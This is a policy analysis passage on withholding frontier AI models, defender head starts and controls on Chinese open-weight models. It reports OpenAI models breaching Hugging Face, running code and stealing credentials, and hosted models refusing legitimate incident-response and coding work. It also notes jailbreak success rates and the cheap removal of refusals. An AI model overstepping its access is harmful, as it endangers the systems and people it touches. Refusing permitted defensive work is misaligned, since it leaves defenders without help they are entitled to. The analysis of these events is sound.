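In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders take 4.8 months on average. For adversaries, an average of six months (λ = 2) is close to recent estimates of how far open models lag. In June, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). With these rates, the fraction is 0.56. For a 30-day window, the part in brackets is 0.31, so the chance of success is 17%. A six-month window raises the chance to 50%, and no window can raise it above 56%.

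These figures allow for the possibility that an adversary gets a substitute in the first week. If the substitute arrives exactly six months after defenders get the model, the chance is 1 − e^(−μτ) for any window of up to six months, which gives 19% for 30 days and 71% for six months. The true chance is probably between the two sets of figures, because a thief can succeed on any day, while an open-weight release has to wait for a training run to end.

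The table applies Commey's formula to defenders of different speeds, with adversaries still averaging six months.

| Average time defenders need | 30-day window | 90-day window | Six-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| Two months | 36% | 65% | 74% |
| 4.8 months | 17% | 37% | 50% |
| One year | 7% | 17% | 26% |
| Two and a half years | 3% | 7% | 12% |

For defenders who need 4.8 months, tripling a 30-day window to 90 days raises the chance of finishing in time from 17% to 37%. Cutting the time they need to two months raises it almost as much, with the window still at 30 days. The last row is closer to biology, where new vaccines and stockpiles may take years, so a window of a few months would seldom be long enough.

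A window can be useful even when the percentage is low. If many organisations work at the same average speed, 17% of them will finish in time on average, and each one that finishes is better protected. The formula also covers only finished protection, so it leaves out the harm that a delay prevents by making attackers wait.

Under the US executive order of June 2, only government testers have the model during the 30 days, and trusted partners get it afterwards. Such a review gives defenders no head start unless the testers pass on what they find. If partners get the model on the same day as the testers, the 30 days both allow for testing and give defenders a head start.

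### Four release policies compared

Commey also uses the model to rank four policies. Each gets a score for social welfare,

*W* = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*,

where *b* is the flow of benefits, *H* is the flow of harm, and *I* is a one-time loss, chiefly the cost of being unable to recall published weights. Part of the harm comes from casual misuse. The rest depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and it grows faster than the gap does, so one large gap is worse than two gaps half its size.

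The paper ranks the policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 uncertain inputs, such as how quickly adversaries find substitutes, how much casual misuse there is and how fast defenders work.

| Policy | What the developer does | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes safeguarded weights | 31.3% |
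| Controlled access | Keeps the model on its servers or behind another gate | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

The 43.6% figure is the share of the chosen input combinations that one policy wins. Neither it nor the other shares are probabilities, because Commey chose the range for each input to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate it from data. Controlled access wins 32.3% of the combinations when Commey widens the ranges and 7.7% when Commey narrows them. The defender-first window beats the next policy by a negligible margin in 118 of its 642 wins.

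How the shares change with the model's assumptions is more informative than their size. Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as adversaries' substitution goes from the slowest quarter of its range to the fastest, which is what the critics would expect. But its share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% as casual misuse goes from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest. In this model, the amount of casual misuse affects the case for restriction more than the speed of a foreign rival does. Safeguards on open weights can be worth having for the same reason, because they stop some people who would not bother to remove them, even though experts can.

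The ranking is of little help in deciding whether to hold a model such as Fable 5 for a month. Three of the four policies end with published weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell their best models as hosted services. Commey would count that as controlled access both before and after a review. The window formula still applies, because it requires only that some defenders get the model before everyone else.

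### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

About 50 organisations got early access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Willison (2026) wrote that restricting the model to them "sounds necessary to me". By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

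Much of the internet runs on open-source software, and its maintainers, who are often volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in severity. By May 22, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, gives a wider count of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 fixed.

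Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before the finder makes it public. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average. With only 75 patches finished, that average may mostly reflect flaws that were easy to fix.

Companies patch faster when they are fixing their own code. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic released in the same period, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so this patching did not depend on withholding a model from release.

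The window was short compared with the time it normally takes to patch a software flaw and get the update installed. Anthropic follows the custom of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users can install the update. If Anthropic reported a flaw on April 7 and the maintainer took the average two weeks to patch it, the 45 days would end on June 5, four days before Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9. On this schedule, a flaw found in mid-April or later would still have been in the process when the window closed.

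A partial substitute for Mythos Preview came from another American company long before one came from China. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on April 23, only 16 days after the partners got Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. An attacker using GPT-5.5 would still have needed to get past OpenAI's safeguards. The first Chinese open-weight model that might match Mythos Preview at writing complete exploits, K3.1 Pro, appeared on October 23, which gave defenders at least six and a half months.

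Partners removed hundreds of serious flaws from widely used software in weeks, and those repairs last after rivals catch up. None of the numbers above measures attacks prevented, and criminals might not have found some of the flaws for years. Even so, the repairs are good evidence against premise 5 where defenders have access to the model during the delay and can fix their own products. The evidence is weaker for open-source projects, where a longer delay would have helped only if maintainers had also had more people to make repairs.

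### From a patch to a protected user

Attackers have become faster too. In March the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). With AI, hackers can now write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. And a patch protects nobody until users install it, which takes longest in places like hospitals and factories that can't easily restart their machines.

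The US government's main response is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, which the June 2 order called for. The White House launched it on July 14, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and too late to help anyone use the time that Anthropic had gained in the spring.

Gold Eagle receives vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates and sends the most urgent ones to people who can act on them. According to ExecutiveGov, it works inside an existing system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA describes it as a supplement to private efforts. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them.

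When Gold Eagle launched, the White House said that the programme had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures for how many had been fixed or how quickly. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that the team behind VINCE lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract thieves. Other experts expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws directly to software makers.

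Companies also have reasons not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former government security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that firms don't know what legal protection they would get if they reported a flaw in their own systems (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) favours relying instead on the existing decentralised system, in which researchers report flaws privately under shared norms, and presents Project Glasswing as the example to follow.

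Several of the critics think the problem lies in fixing flaws rather than finding them. Luta Security says that "bug identification was never the bottleneck" and wants governments to pay the open-source maintainers who make the repairs. A commentary in CyberScoop warns that Gold Eagle could collect information and hold meetings but stall when it reaches the hard part. Dan Lorenc of the security firm Chainguard was more hopeful about one function, telling people which flaws affect them and what to do. That would probably help smaller organisations most, since they are the least able to work it out alone.

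Gold Eagle is meant to raise μ in Commey's formula. If it halved the average time defenders need, from 4.8 months to 2.4, the chance of success in a 30-day window would rise from 17% to 31%. But nobody outside the programme can tell whether it has shortened that time. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

### What restriction costs defenders

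Defenders can lose access to a model in several ways. A government can cut off everyone's access, as the Commerce Department did in June, when even Project Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. A developer can give access to too few organisations. Anthropic started with about 50 and added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the expansion still left out nearly every hospital and water utility. A model that is on sale can also refuse work that defenders need.

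Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July 2026, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. The models had uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes datasets. This let them run code on one of its servers, collect passwords and other credentials, and move into several internal systems over a weekend. According to Commey, OpenAI said in August that the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

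Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the records, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records inside the company, which would not have been possible with a hosted model. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that this choice of model drew more attention than the attack itself. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats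 the episode as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other.

The incident shows that restriction can hurt a defender, but it is only one case. Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with the hosted models on the same records once their safeguards were removed, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to have a tested model of their own ready before an attack.

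The refusals came from the developers' safeguards, and no government was withholding those models at the time. But release controls can lead to more refusals. The stricter classifier that got Fable 5 back on sale also blocks more harmless coding requests. Reviewers who count only successful jailbreaks will tend to push developers towards safeguards that refuse too much, so reviewers should also measure how often safeguards block legitimate security work.

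Developers can reduce this drawback without removing safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted security professionals use its models without some of the usual blocks. Commey proposes an emergency mode for known incident responders, with secure logs, a review afterwards and permission limited to a single case. Such arrangements have to be in place before an attack, because a company under attack can't wait a week to be verified.

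### Downloading a model and running it

Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model within days because it had suitable servers and engineers who knew how to use them. Most organisations have neither, and the largest models need far more hardware than GLM-5.2 does. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on a system with at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. By contrast, the smaller of the two open models that OpenAI published in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have.

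Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and the day a particular kind of user can run it. For K3, the first three dates fell within 11 days. A national laboratory with its own cluster might have had K3 running soon afterwards. A small clinic or a lone criminal with a laptop still can't run it.

The hardware requirement gives defenders some extra time against attackers who want a model that nobody can monitor, but not against those willing to use someone else's servers. Those attackers can pay Moonshot, or another company that hosts K3, for each request. With the cheapest Chinese models, an attempt at a complex attack can cost as little as a dollar or two. Hosts can refuse suspicious customers, but K3 itself did not refuse exploit work in the British and American tests. The hardware requirement also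 shrinks as smaller models reach the same ability, which Toner estimates often takes only a couple of years.

Attackers benefit from a capable model only if they run it or find someone to run it for them, but many defenders can benefit without doing either. A clinic that installs its software supplier's updates is safer if the supplier used early access to a strong model to find and fix flaws, even if nobody at the clinic has ever used AI.

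## Rules that reach Chinese models

Defenders lose their head start when a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model, so a rule that delayed publication would give them more time. Critics argue that a national review binds only the developers within one government's reach (premise 1) and that some of the others release what they build (premise 3). Beijing could make premise 3 false by restricting its own companies. Other governments have little control over what a company in Beijing uploads, but they can set conditions for selling and using its models. Washington and Beijing could also agree to hold back equally capable models for the same length of time.

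### China's own controls

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who offers generative AI services to the public in mainland China, through an app or a programming interface. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as any popular chatbot could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the state. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from. Regulators can suspend a provider that refuses to correct violations and block foreign services that don't comply.

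The measures exempt companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer that only uploads model weights to an American website therefore seems to be exempt. If someone in China builds a public chatbot with those weights, the measures apply to the chatbot's operator. Moonshot has to follow the measures for its Kimi app in China, but they don't clearly require it to have K3's weights assessed before publishing them abroad.

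The duties also suit a company that hosts a model better than one that publishes its weights. A provider must stop its service from producing illegal content and must warn or cut off users who break the law. Moonshot can do neither for a copy of K3 on someone else's server. Most of the forbidden content is political or social, such as subversion, separatism, obscenity and false information, and the measures include no test of hacking ability.

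According to the title of Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026), China can already control model releases. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) finds instead that no current mechanism gives regulators a standard way to block a model before release or decide who can have it. Which account is right depends largely on what counts as a release. Regulators can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public, and Just Security notes that foreign developers face the same screening. For weights published abroad, Trivium's account fits the text of the measures better. The Commerce Ministry also discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai last summer, which it would have had less reason to do if officials could already impose them.

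Those talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released, according to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Officials had not decided anything, and any limits might apply only to future models. A panel of Chinese legal scholars has suggested three tiers: a simple filing requirement for basic tools, a security review for stronger ones, and a ban on foreign access to the most sensitive ones.

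Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the week* describes the likely direction as "selective openness", in which good-enough models stay open but the best do not. Even a mild version, in which Beijing made Moonshot withhold each model's weights until its next model was out, would have delayed K3's weights by about three months. That is close to Chinese developers' entire lag on some estimates.

Beijing may not need a new law to delay a model's release. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. If the government can restrict their travel, it can probably also persuade their employers to postpone uploading a model.

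Some developers are becoming less open for commercial reasons. Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro and Z.ai published GLM-5.3, so premise 3 still held for the strongest Chinese models of the autumn.

China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover the decision to publish weights. The critics' argument depends on whether the law will apply to releases abroad, and whether officials will test for dangerous abilities as well as political content.

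### The House committees' report

The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on November 20 after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics.

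The committees found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Much of this use is hard to trace, they found. They attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation and regard open release as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. They warn that ordinary tests may miss some of the models' security problems. Three companies are enough to show why a business might choose a Chinese model, but too few to show how common that choice is. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

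The most important evidence about release controls concerns Z.ai, which the committees call Zhipu. They write that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model, apparently GLM-5.3, about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own. NIST identified it as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The House Homeland Security Committee does not name the developer or the test in its foreword. If the finding is right, a Chinese company matched Mythos Preview about five months after its announcement, sooner than K3's results or the July forecasts suggested. Since the average lag was seven months, this would also remove most of the already weak evidence that withholding Mythos Preview slowed Chinese developers.

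The committees also describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This supports premise 4, that harm depends on who can use a capability, not on whose model supplies it. But it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed without DeepSeek.

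The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works for the way a cheap product spreads, but less well for the expense of removing it. A company may take months to replace a model, according to the committees, but it doesn't have to remove equipment from towers. Finding the model is harder than finding a radio, because someone may have altered it, renamed it and built it into another product.

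Smalley (2026), writing in The Record, lists several of the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These measures would reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but they would not stop Z.ai from publishing its next model.

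### Bans and narrower limits

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to restrict Chinese models and dropped all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered adding more Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to protect innovation stopped these efforts, but some of those officials have since left.

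K3 revived the idea in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, and other officials suggested using emergency powers over foreign commerce. But TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) found no blanket ban in force on July 28, and later measures were narrow. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's technology off the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November officials were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage use of the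 models without angering industry or Beijing.

The Defense Department already bars its contractors from using DeepSeek. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2026), the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed extending the bar to other Chinese models and to every federal contractor, partly to create demand for American alternatives.

The Entity List is a poor tool for stopping publication. Z.ai is already on it, which makes it harder for American companies to supply Z.ai, but the company still trained and published GLM-5.3.

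Enforcing a ban on downloaded weights would be harder still. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that copies are on many public sites and file-sharing networks, and that a company can run one in a data centre with no internet connection. If the company retrains and compresses the model, an inspector may struggle to tell where it came from. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot, that a ban was "ultimately impossible" and might raise free-speech problems. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

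Governments have more power over the companies that sell access to models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise says that firms that provide access to models are often the best placed to act. K3 needs so much hardware that most customers will pay a hosting company to run it. This gives a government some control over K3, but much less over a small model that runs on a laptop.

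All these limits are weakest against criminals. A South Korean law against using DeepSeek would have stopped the banks from using it, but probably not their attacker. Restrictions on use make more sense as protection for users against dangers such as hidden flaws or weak safeguards. In one jailbreak test described by TechRepublic, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models answered 8%. A company that lets such a model handle customer accounts has good reason to worry, regardless of which models attackers use.

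### The case for open weights

Lawful users would lose a good deal under a broad ban. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) describes a joint statement by 32 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla. The signatories argued that open weights let an organisation keep its data on its own machines, adapt a model to its work and avoid depending on one supplier. Open weights also increase competition, which lowers prices, and let many independent teams look for flaws. Hugging Face found in July that defenders also need models as capable as those attackers use.

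The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Several also have a commercial interest in open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Microsoft rents out servers. But companies with nothing to sell in this market also benefit. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers that businesses across the economy save money with open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

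Companies choose Chinese models mainly because of price, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Anyone with servers can offer a published model, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing. The institute proposes giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Hedlin also wants the government to prioritize safer American open models, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Limits on only American open models would probably increase the use of Chinese ones, as Just Security has warned.

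These are strong arguments against a ban, but they don't show that open models should be exempt from testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks as other developers must. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also reject a simple choice between open and closed. Testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, because nobody can recall an open model once it is published.

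### Testing as a condition of sale

Just Security's proposal would allow a model into the American market only if it passed a test covering hacking, help with biological weapons and the ability to escape human control. A developer would have to withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. Complaints about distillation would go to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports made with stolen intellectual property. This would separate the question of whether a model is dangerous from whether its developer copied another model.

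A Chinese developer might accept such tests if it wanted American customers for its hosted service or paid licences. If it only gave the model file away, a ban on sales would hardly affect it. American leverage should grow as Chinese companies start charging for their models.

The European Union's AI Act already covers Chinese models. It applies to any general-purpose model that a developer places on the European market, including as a free download, wherever the developer is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

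The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. K3 could fall just below the threshold. It activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, which suggests about 50 billion active parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so 20 trillion tokens would require

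6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The true figure could be higher, because some parameters are always active and later training adds more computation. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if the model's abilities warrant it. Even so, efficient training could let a model close to the frontier avoid a rule based on computation. Developers might lose the open-source exemption if their licences require large users to negotiate separately, because a licence with that condition is not really open.

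Under the Act, developers do their own testing and can release a model without a waiting period or approval. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult.

| Rule | Effect on weights already downloaded | Cost to lawful users |
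|---|---|---|
| Bar on use in federal contract work | Contractors must stop using them for that work | Higher prices and the work of switching |
| Mandatory disclosure | None, unless publicity persuades a company to switch | Some paperwork and possible damage to reputation |
| Liability for hosts | None for people who run their own copies | Fewer hosts and probably higher prices |
| General ban | Use becomes illegal but remains hard to detect | Loss of cheap models, including for security work |
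| US test before sale | Businesses might have to drop a model that fails | Delays, and fewer models if developers refuse the test |
| EU AI Act | The developer can withdraw its own offer but can't recall copies | Some developers may avoid the European market |

### What governments have agreed

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help if a model escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers in the other country, but it wouldn't stop companies in either country from releasing models.

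The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, but neither side's account of the meeting mentions a rule about releases. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

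Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the compact could establish some of the testing that a release rule needs. But the announcement doesn't include a capability threshold or a waiting period.

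### What a matching rule would need

Suppose an American model is ready on day 0 and an equally capable Chinese one on day *L*. If only the United States imposes a hold of *d* days, the public gets the capability after min(*d*, *L*) days. If China also holds its model for *d* days, that model comes out on day *L* + *d*, *L* days after the American one. The public then waits the full *d* days, however long the hold, and neither country gains on the other.

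This works only if every developer close to the frontier takes part. If a developer in a third country is *M* days behind the American leader and doesn't wait, the delay can't exceed *M* days. So an agreement between two governments might work at first, but it would have to include other governments as their developers caught up.

The governments would need a shared threshold. The American benchmark is classified, so the United States would have to reveal it or develop another one with China. The joint British and American test of K3 could serve as a basis. A rule could cover any model that takes full control of the test program using at least five of the 41 Chrome flaws. In July, that rule would have covered the leading American models but not K3. Testers would need fresh, secret tasks, since a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. They would also have to remove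 the model's refusals before testing, because anyone can do so once the weights are published. The House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars.

A common waiting period would be harder to agree on, because hosted models and open weights carry different risks. A developer can withdraw a hosted model if somebody finds a problem after release but can't withdraw published weights, which is a good reason to require a longer wait for weights. However, Chinese developers publish the weights of more of their best models than American developers do, so Beijing might regard the longer wait as aimed at Chinese companies. One compromise would be for both countries to allow hosted access after the common period and publication of the weights some months later.

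Checking compliance should be easier than in most arms control, at least for open weights. Anyone can see when a developer publishes a file, and testers can download it and measure what the model can do. The developer could prove it had waited by registering the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, on the day the wait began. Hosted models would require more trust or some inspection, since outsiders never see the file. A model used only inside a company wouldn't violate a release rule.

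The worst problem is that a violation can't be reversed. A country that builds too many missiles can dismantle them, but it can't recall a model after the weights are published. A government could also allow weights to leak and claim they were stolen. Beijing has discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI as national security crimes, which would make that excuse less convincing. Ideally, Just Security would have a neutral international agency do the testing, and both governments would accept its results.

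### Why China might match or defect

The table compares a short hold with a long one, assuming a Chinese developer is five months behind and plans to publish its weights. The timeline starts in the month when the American model is ready.

| Length of hold | American hosted release | Chinese weights if China matches | Chinese weights if China defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | month 2 | month 7 | month 5 |
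| 8 months | month 8 | month 13 | month 5 |

A Chinese developer that breaks the agreement during the two-month hold publishes two months earlier, but still after the American developer. With the eight-month hold, it would have the market to itself for three months. An agreement would add the most delay when the hold is longer than China's lag, but that is also when China would gain the most by breaking it.

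Let *g* be what China gains from each day of earlier release, *c* the harm to China from that day of release, and *P* what it would lose by breaking the agreement, such as access to a market. China does better by matching if

*P* > (*g* − *c*)*d*.

If *c* is larger than *g*, Beijing has reason to hold the model back even without an agreement. If *g* is larger, the incentive to comply has to grow with the length of the hold. Nobody has measured *c* or *g*. *g* would jump once the hold lasted longer than the lag. Moonshot and Beijing would also weigh *c* and *g* differently, because Moonshot gets the customers and the fame while most of the harm falls on other people, so Beijing might want to wait when Moonshot doesn't.

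China currently gains a lot from early release. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, warns that American developers could lose the worldwide user base, and with it the power to set technical standards. Chinese models have attracted those users partly because people can download them. If Chinese companies come to earn more from hosted services, they will gain less from giving away their best weights. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Reuters' warning that such limits would probably raise costs for many businesses, so foreign users would pay for some of the added safety.

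Beijing also has reasons to fear its own companies' models. Trivium China points out that Americans without access to the best American models could use a Chinese open-weight model to attack China, and that attacks on other countries with Chinese models would cause Beijing diplomatic trouble. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on a Chinese bank, that would probably do more than such essays to change Beijing's mind.

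The United States can't offer a matching rule yet either. Its review is voluntary and exempts open models, so Beijing could reasonably ask why Moonshot should wait when Meta and Nvidia don't have to. Congress would first have to bind American developers, including those that publish weights. The House committees want more American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones. Such models might reduce what China gains by publishing early, but they would also give Washington more American releases to hold back.
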